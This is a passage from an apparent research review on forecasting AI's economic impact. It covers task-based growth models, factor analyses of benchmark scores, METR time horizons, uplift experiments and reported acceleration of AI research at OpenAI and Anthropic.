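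A single stock of ideas also drives progress in every task. An idea that doubles machine productivity in accounting doubles it in plumbing too, though the starting levels differ. Machines therefore take over tasks in a fixed order, and the stock of ideas plays the same role as effective compute in the AI forecasting models. Jones and Tonetti fit the order to their estimates for 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023, which contain no information about the final fifth of tasks. Their three assumptions about the last tasks address that uncertainty, but the projections for the next few decades are almost the same under all three.

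AI research has no separate role either. The same automation process applies to goods and ideas, so AI cannot automate its own development while people still do most other work. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, model research sector by sector, so AI can automate software research first. Jones and Tonetti's projection based on computers allows for faster progress, but spreads it evenly across the economy and bases it on data from 1987 to 2017.

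The model also has no digital workers like those in GATE, which a company can copy as fast as it can supply computing power. It treats AI as capital and assumes that the economy always invests 20% of its output. Within each task, capital can fully replace labour, so an AI system can take a person's place once it is cheaper. But the model does not include a single system becoming able to do thousands of different jobs at once, followed by a rush of investment in computing to run it.

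The blog Bayesian Investor puts most weight on that generality. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when learning began to transfer between tasks, and that statistics ending between 2017 and 2023 stop too early to show the effect. It predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some jobs, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several more decades.

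Both sides could use nearly the same growth model. Bayesian Investor expects that entering its own assumptions about robots into Jones and Tonetti's model would produce its growth forecast, and it accepts that other weak links, such as energy, will remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) similarly argues that the standard forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. That is a claim about technology, which the historical data cannot settle. But the evidence for robots by 2030 is weaker than the evidence for progress in cognitive work, and Bayesian Investor relies partly on extending METR's time horizons, which mostly concern software, to physical tasks.

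### Two estimates for the next ten years

Other economists have used task models to estimate AI's effect over a single decade. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) estimates 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's total over ten years is also about 0.7 points, which is the figure Wachter and Wachter report, so the two estimates are easy to confuse.

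Acemoglu's estimate is essentially a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating within ten years × average cost saving

AI affects about 4.6% of the economy (20% times 23%) and makes that part about 14% cheaper, for a total gain of about 0.7%.

Aghion and Bunel dispute the inputs rather than the method. They argue that a larger share of tasks is exposed and expect falling costs to make more of them worth automating. Because the method multiplies the inputs together, moderate disagreements about each one can produce a tenfold difference in the result. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of tasks were exposed, half of those were worth automating and the cost saving was 23%, the gain would be about 7% over ten years, or 0.7 percentage points a year.

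Acemoglu's first two inputs now look too low. The 20% reflects what language models could do in 2023, before they could work on a task for hours. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which often needs a custom system for each workplace, whereas many firms can use the same language model with little adaptation. But the formula leaves out the time firms need to reorganise, which could hold back the gains for much of the decade.

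Even a gain of 0.7 points might be hard to recognise in the statistics. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) cites research suggesting that national accounts may miss benefits such as saved time and better quality. AI's contribution might also replace that of older technologies instead of adding to it. Jones raises the pessimistic possibility that it took a succession of great inventions just to keep growth at 2%, and that AI is the next one. In that case, the growth rate would not change even if Aghion and Bunel are right about AI's contribution.

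## Benchmark statistics: do AI abilities rise together?

In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, as in most AI forecasts, one quantity drives progress at every task. Testers can check that assumption directly, because they run the same AI models on many different benchmarks and can look for a general factor behind the scores.

### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose five models take three tests, each with an average score of 50.

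| Model | Maths | Coding | Vision | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −41 | −13 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 20 | −22 | 23 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 | −1 | −14 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 | 12 | 7 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 80 | 52 | −3 |

Maths and coding scores have a correlation of 0.95. Vision scores correlate less strongly with maths (0.75) and coding (0.55). *Principal component analysis* replaces the three columns of scores with new ones, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The weights for the first new column capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Here they are 0.62 for maths, 0.58 for coding and 0.52 for vision, applied to each score's distance from the average of 50. Model A is 30 points below average in maths and coding and 10 below in vision, so its value in the first new column is −41.

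This first component accounts for 84% of the variation. If the test scores were uncorrelated, it would account for about a third. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, accounts for nearly all the rest. It gives coding a weight of 0.55 and vision a weight of −0.82, so model B gets a high value because it is better at coding, and worse at vision, than its overall level would suggest.

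*Factor analysis* is similar but assumes that unobserved abilities, called factors, produce the scores. It explains only the variance that tests share, so a factor's percentage of that shared variance is not comparable with a component's percentage of total variance. With either method, the analyst must decide how many dimensions to keep. Under one common rule, parallel analysis, the analyst keeps a dimension only if it explains more variance than the corresponding dimension in random data of the same size.

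### One dominant factor

For real AI models, the first component is nearly as large as in the invented table. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In that snapshot, 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) had scores on all twelve tests. The first component explained 79.4% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept no others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor with 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. It used the same leaderboard, so the two results are not independent. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a similar pattern in Epoch's own collection. The median correlation between two tests is 0.73, and it is only slightly lower across categories (0.68)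 than within them (0.79).

Zhu set out four hypotheses before starting the analysis, and two failed, including one about release dates. Newer models do better at almost everything, which can produce a general factor on its own. For example, if maths and coding scores were unrelated among models released in the same month, but release date explained 80% of the variation in each, their correlation across the whole leaderboard would still be 0.8. Zhu predicted that adjusting for release date would reduce the first factor's share of common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%.

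That near miss reveals little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points. When Zhu counted each base model only once, the drop was 24 points. A forecaster also has no reason to discard the part of the factor that tracks the date, since it includes real progress. But abilities can rise together over time for separate reasons, in which case they may not keep doing so.

The other failed hypothesis was that four economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the adjustment for release date. These tests imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. They separated from the other benchmarks only when Zhu made the analysis extract three factors. Parallel analysis did not support extracting three, and the three factors were strongly correlated.

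Zhu's prediction test suggests that economic benchmarks add some information to exam-style ones. The average of a model's scores on the other eleven tests explained 77% of the variation in its score on an economic benchmark, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was about as large for the eight non-economic tests, so the average leaves out some information, but none that is specifically economic. The advantage of three factors also depends on the prediction method. It reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well.

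### Studies that find several abilities

Other researchers have found more than one factor. According to Zhu's review, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* lists Burnell's three as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhu points out that the number depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as well as on the data, so a study that finds eight factors doesn't necessarily contradict one that finds a single factor.

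*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 openly available models. The researchers preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor. They also scored higher on the factor specific to a broad knowledge test, but size had little reliable effect on the other five. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, strongly raised the instruction-following factor and seemed to lower the one for informal multi-step reasoning. A developer can therefore improve one ability at the expense of another, which a forecasting model with a single capability number cannot represent.

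The general factor may be mostly a measure of model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used results from a related leaderboard and found that the dominant factor disappeared when the statistical model let size influence several abilities separately. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. These results give fairly good support to forecasts based on effective compute, because they suggest that compute improves many abilities at once, but weaker support to the idea that those abilities are a single ability.

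### Putting models and tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume a single factor from the start. Their problem is that most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. They assume that a model's score on a test is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and a the test's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Models that took both an old and a new test connect the two, so a computer can estimate every capability and difficulty together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs.

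The formula has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an invented test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, it would predict 17% and 93%.

The scale predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explains 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explains 81%. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the same scores. In a harder test, they used the scale to predict the time horizons METR had measured for models set aside for this test. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

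The errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse. Ho and colleagues chose one dimension for simplicity and state that AI capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number".

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used much the same data to examine what the single number leaves out. The first component explained only about half of the variance, perhaps because the tests were more varied than Zhu's. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues describe the profile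 as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

Burnham uses this component to ask why the first component is so large. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds produce the same correlations. Burnham takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

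The difference matters for extrapolation. In a deep world, general progress should improve performance even on tasks that nobody has trained for. In a contingent world, models could remain unable to do a task that developers neglect while the index keeps rising, and the general factor would last only as long as developers kept investing in everything.

### Rising together without arriving together

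Even with a perfect general factor, AI could reach human level at different tasks at different times. In the following invented example, four models differ only in effective compute.

| | Coding score | Visual puzzle score |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 10²⁶ effective FLOP | 40 | 10 |
| 10²⁷ | 50 | 15 |
| 10²⁸ | 60 | 20 |
| 10²⁹ | 70 | 25 |
| Human professionals | 50 | 60 |

The correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, and the first component explains 100% of the variance. But AI matches people at coding with 10²⁷ effective FLOP and, if the trend continues, will need 10³⁶ to match them at visual puzzles. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI will reach the second threshold nine years after the first.

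Factor analysis can't detect the gap because it starts by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by the spread of scores, which removes all information about how hard the test is. It also doesn't use human scores.

Ho and colleagues' formula keeps this information in the difficulty it assigns to each test. Two tests can rank every model identically even if their difficulties are two units apart. Ho and colleagues estimate from families of Llama models trained with the same methods that a tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly 0.39 units to a model's capability. A two-unit difference in difficulty therefore corresponds to about five orders of magnitude of training compute.

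Two abilities could be negatively correlated across models yet reach human level in the same year, for example if one company specialised in coding and another in vision. Employers can use a different model for each task, so the automation share depends on the best model for each task.

A strong general factor supports using one quantity for the horizontal axis of an automation curve. It does not favor a threshold model over a task-based one, because it does not show how far apart the tasks' requirements are, and that spread largely determines how quickly automation proceeds.

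### Measuring the unevenness

To measure jaggedness, researchers need human scores on the same tests. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a *jaggedness profile* that expresses each of an AI's scores as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, limited to plus or minus 3. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of those numbers, so it is zero for an AI whose number is the same on every test.

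Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with two tests. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, while humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On abstract visual puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above on mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91. Two tests are far too few to conclude from this drop that AI is becoming less jagged.

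The limit of 3 also creates a problem for forecasting. Once an AI is more than three standard deviations above people on every test, its index is zero, however much its abilities differ. The index would therefore fall toward zero as AI improved, even if those differences were growing.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends Ho and colleagues' formula to four abilities and compares models with nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It uses more than one dimension because a single ranking cannot fit both models and people. Most people find puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern.

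| Ability | AI compared with people, late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic work, such as long software tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Passes committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence, such as abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts | Reaches experts in spring 2027 and passes top performers by mid-2028 |

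The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest models. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on the science questions, and models are projected to pass experts on abstract puzzles about four years after that crossing. The science result probably exaggerates AI's lead in research, because these tests reward recall across a whole field, and even experts answered only 43% of one chemistry test correctly.

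The dates are very uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the researchers had to assume, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. In four of ten runs, the analysis placed the human groups differently, with AI about to pass all of them at agentic work but still below average people at abstract puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well. In both, AI reaches human level at different times for different abilities, but the order of the two remaining abilities differs.

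Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on tasks psychologists use to examine people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening empty ones. People find it hard to remember which boxes they have opened. The models had the full history, but several still did very badly when the boxes appeared as an image. In one condition, adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

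Scores on the image version of another test, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). That figure is imprecise because there were so few models, but it suggests that a general factor from mostly text-based tests may not extend to visual reasoning. Some apparent jaggedness is also noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy image version of the box task, with a standard deviation of 0.38. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore recommends reporting the uncertainty of every ability in a profile.

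### Time horizons in different domains

Time horizons show unevenness in hours rather than standard deviations. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to existing benchmarks outside its usual software tasks.

| Domain | Length of task AI completed half the time, early 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
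| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the leading group and improving at a similar pace, much like the two tests in the invented example. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power of about 0.45. If that also holds for computer use, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter corresponds to an effective compute gap of 3.6 to 4.4 orders of magnitude. That is close to Davidson's best guess of four for the gap between performing 20% of cognitive tasks and performing all of them, although the two gaps measure different things. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the lag. On one of these benchmarks, the makers attributed 75% of failures to them.

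Self-driving was falling further behind. Over five years, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every twenty months grows eightfold. A single scale can fit both growth rates only if progress on it translates into hours at a different rate in each domain.

The time-horizon measure doesn't work in some domains. METR found that the length of a video hardly affected whether models could answer questions about it, so a horizon in minutes of video would mean little. The studies also cover only a small part of the economy. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

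### What a point is worth

A score can show that one model is ahead of another without showing by how much. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. Ratings based on head-to-head contests have a clearer meaning, since equal steps correspond to equal changes in the odds of winning, but they measure only success against others. Lewis compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, to IQ, because on both scales assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of each interval. Epoch AI calls a value on the index, on its own, "an abstract number".

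The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale is 1.05 units. GPT-5 can do tasks about 48 times as long as GPT-4 can, according to their conversion to time horizons. The same gap is equivalent to an increase in training compute of about 190-fold to 6,300-fold, depending on which family of Llama models is used for the conversion. Whether progress is steady also depends on the unit. Capability at the frontier has risen linearly on their scale, by about 0.55 units a year, but the same progress is exponential growth in the time horizon.

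The choice of unit does not have to affect a task-based forecast. If a forecaster stretched the top of the capability scale and redrew the automation curve to match, every task would become automatable on the same date as before. But nobody has observed the curve beyond existing models, so forecasters have to extrapolate it. If they assume that the index will gain the same number of points each year and that each point will automate the same share of tasks, they are making an assumption about units that no benchmark can check.

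Time horizons have a familiar unit, but their level depends on whose time the tester measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on which people are used for comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. When horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, so this uncertainty affects what a horizon means more than when the trend reaches it.

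### Which models and tests enter the table

The size of the general factor depends partly on which models and tests the analyst includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that when a test has few scores spread over many years, differences in release date raise its correlations with other tests. Leaderboards consist mostly of general-purpose language models. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, and a table with many such systems would have a much weaker general factor.

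Another problem is that many entries in Hardy and colleagues' data are modified versions of a few base models, which gives the largest model families too much influence on the result. But removing near-duplicates does not necessarily weaken the factor. When Zhu counted each base model once, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90%.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Zhu left out the one benchmark with images because too few models had taken it, and when the four-axis study fits a single scale, it drops eight tests that people find easy. Both decisions have practical reasons, but they remove the kind of test least likely to follow the same pattern as the rest. METR adds that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that their makers may favour areas where they expect progress soon. Burnham suspects that tests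 on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would partly offset this.

Benchmarks also leave out whole kinds of work. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in the benchmarks it studied. METR's own tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

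METR's latest results include *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Unlike code or mathematics, a new research direction has no automatic check that developers could use in training. Hardly any of the tests behind the general factor measure this kind of judgement. If it is among the last abilities AI acquires, its rate of progress will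 largely determine when AI can do all of AI research.

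## Observed use: how much work AI has taken over so far

A forecaster who uses an automation curve needs to know what share of work AI can do now and how quickly that share is rising. Most of the evidence concerns AI research, because AI companies have begun to publish records of how they use AI themselves.

### Time horizons since March 2025

In March 2025 the best AI had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours from a new, harder set with checkable answers. The length of task they could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. In January, after expanding its task suite, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023.

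The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite. ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people who attempted the hardest tasks were the most skilled, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and AI has improved faster than the trend indicates. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

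Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with each doubling of task length. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

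### Sudden or gradual automation

In AI companies' records, AI becomes unreliable at much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two by horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, against nearly 27 hours for a benchmark-based estimate of the best AI in September. Part of the difference comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matches the models, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

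The gap is smaller at lower success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Together with the 12-minute figure, this suggests that their success rate falls by about 30 percentage points when tasks become ten times as long. METR's results from March 2025 imply a fall of about 50 points for the same increase in length, since AI succeeded at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. The MIT FutureTech group's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, in which workers judged AI's performance on text-based job tasks, found a fall of only 7 points.

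These slopes determine how suddenly AI takes over a given task. The last column below assumes that the length of task AI can do at any given level of performance grows tenfold each year.

| Kind of work | Fall in success rate for tasks ten times as long | Time for a task to go from 20% to 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | about 50 points | 14 months |
| Research work inside OpenAI | about 30 points | 2 years |
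| Text-based job tasks | about 7 points | 8 to 9 years |

Automation therefore looks fairly sudden for any one software task but gradual for office work. The years are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that progress is equally fast in all three kinds of work. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predict.

A time horizon can also exaggerate progress when success rates fall as slowly with task length as they do for office work. If AI became 7 percentage points more reliable at tasks of every length, its horizon would grow tenfold, but an employer might hardly notice.

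Success rates from records of real work are also hard to interpret. Naam responds to the objection that some requests may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no AI could succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks. Researchers also tend to give their agents harder tasks as AI improves, so the success rate can stay flat. Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

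### Measuring uplift

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems by giving people the same work with different tools. In its best-known early experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task done by experienced software developers. As *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes, the AI tools of early 2025 made those developers 19% slower. The developers believed AI had made them faster.

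People can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, which is a reason to distrust surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier evidence that people struggle to give calibrated answers on this subject.

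More recent tools give a very different result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

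The experiment compares two AI models, so it does not measure the uplift over working without AI. Under the 1/(1−f) formula, an uplift 1.8 times as high means that the share of work left to people has fallen to 55% of its former level, for example from 50% to 28%. But AI does best at checkable tasks such as optimising a script, so a project that also involved choosing what to study would probably show a smaller gain. The experiment also counts only active human time, so calendar time may have fallen less.

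### What AI companies report

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

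Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match such figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. A forecaster who took the estimate to mean that f is 75% and research is four times as fast would therefore probably overstate the speedup.

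The figure of 75% is misleading because automation changes which tasks are worth doing. Suppose a researcher used to spend a day running one experiment, and agents now run that experiment and three less promising variants. The agents appear to do four days of work, but a year earlier the company would have paid a person to do only one of those days. A forecast based on the original list of tasks should count the three variants only for what they add to the research.

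Code output has the same problem. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time and nothing could replace the other half. Even if coding took no time, researchers could do only twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. Kwa points out in a note on Anthropic's figures that a strict bottleneck outside coding therefore limits how much code output can rise. A larger increase means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the extra code is worth little. One reader commenting on the note describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

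### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company's progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

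METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

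METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private company report with a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low.

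Even if METR's estimate is right, we can infer little from it about f, the automation share. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. The value of f this implies depends on how much research labour matters to progress.

| If doubling research labour makes progress | AI does this share of the work |
|---|---|
| twice as fast (Amdahl's law) | 44% |
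| 27% faster (α = 0.35) | 81% |
| 7% faster (α = 0.1) | 99.7% |

The last two rows use the ends of the range in Kwa's forecasting model, which assumed an automation share of 25% to 50% in January 2026. The final figure is hard to reconcile with people still setting priorities and judging results. Either labour matters more than assumed there, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes. The calculation also attributes all progress to research. If some of it comes from larger training runs, AI must have sped up the rest by more than 1.8 times, and the shares would be higher.

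Another uncertainty is that the index mostly measures work with clear answers, so the pace of progress on it could double while progress in research judgement speeds up much less.

Epoch AI has tried to estimate automation directly by listing over sixty AI research tasks and having its staff judge, on a scale from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one. To calculate f from these ratings, a forecaster would also need to know how much each task contributes to research, but repeating the ratings could still show which tasks are becoming automated.

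### Giving an agent the whole project

The strongest evidence that AI still cannot do some research tasks comes from experiments in which agents had to carry out a whole research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI credits and access to specialised chips. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

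The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The collaborators had also given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, but the authors firmly rejected both papers. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

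The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both left more than half of their AI credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing direction.

The AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults that the human authors later identified. If AI is better at recognising poor research than at avoiding it, developers might be able to use its reviews to train better research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the reviewers could distinguish good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

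Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The result may also apply more to open-ended research than to AI development in general, since Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of AI development consists of improving well-specified measures. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

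Agents have done much better at research tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as optimising models at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and using weaker models to train stronger ones. These tasks do not require an agent to choose its own hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise that it should start again.

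### Whether bottlenecks explain the pattern

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to automate engineering before the generation of ideas, and automation has proceeded in that order so far. Coding and experiments have also increased faster than overall progress, as a task model with σ below 1 would predict.

The results at Anthropic are consistent with the failures of fully automated research. An agent working alone has nobody to supply the judgement it lacks, so it can produce a worthless paper even if its engineering is perfect. When a company automates engineering, its researchers can reallocate their time from engineering to choosing experiments.

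*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Progress can still be speeding up under a bottleneck model. Under Amdahl's law with full reallocation, going from 50% to 75% automation doubles the uplift, even if people must do the last quarter of the work forever. In a multi-ability model, the same pattern could arise because AI's judgement improves more slowly than its coding. But the acceleration counts against a literal threshold model, in which AI has no effect on research until it can do practically all of it.

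Full automation still seems some way off. In September, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. According to FutureSearch (2026), the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

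### Ordinary jobs

Outside AI research, high benchmark scores do not guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's operations. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. One research organisation is not very representative of the economy, and a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save time.

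*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* covers a far broader sample of jobs, but its selection of tasks favours AI, so its success rates are not an estimate of f for the whole economy, or even for all office work. They also measure capability rather than use.

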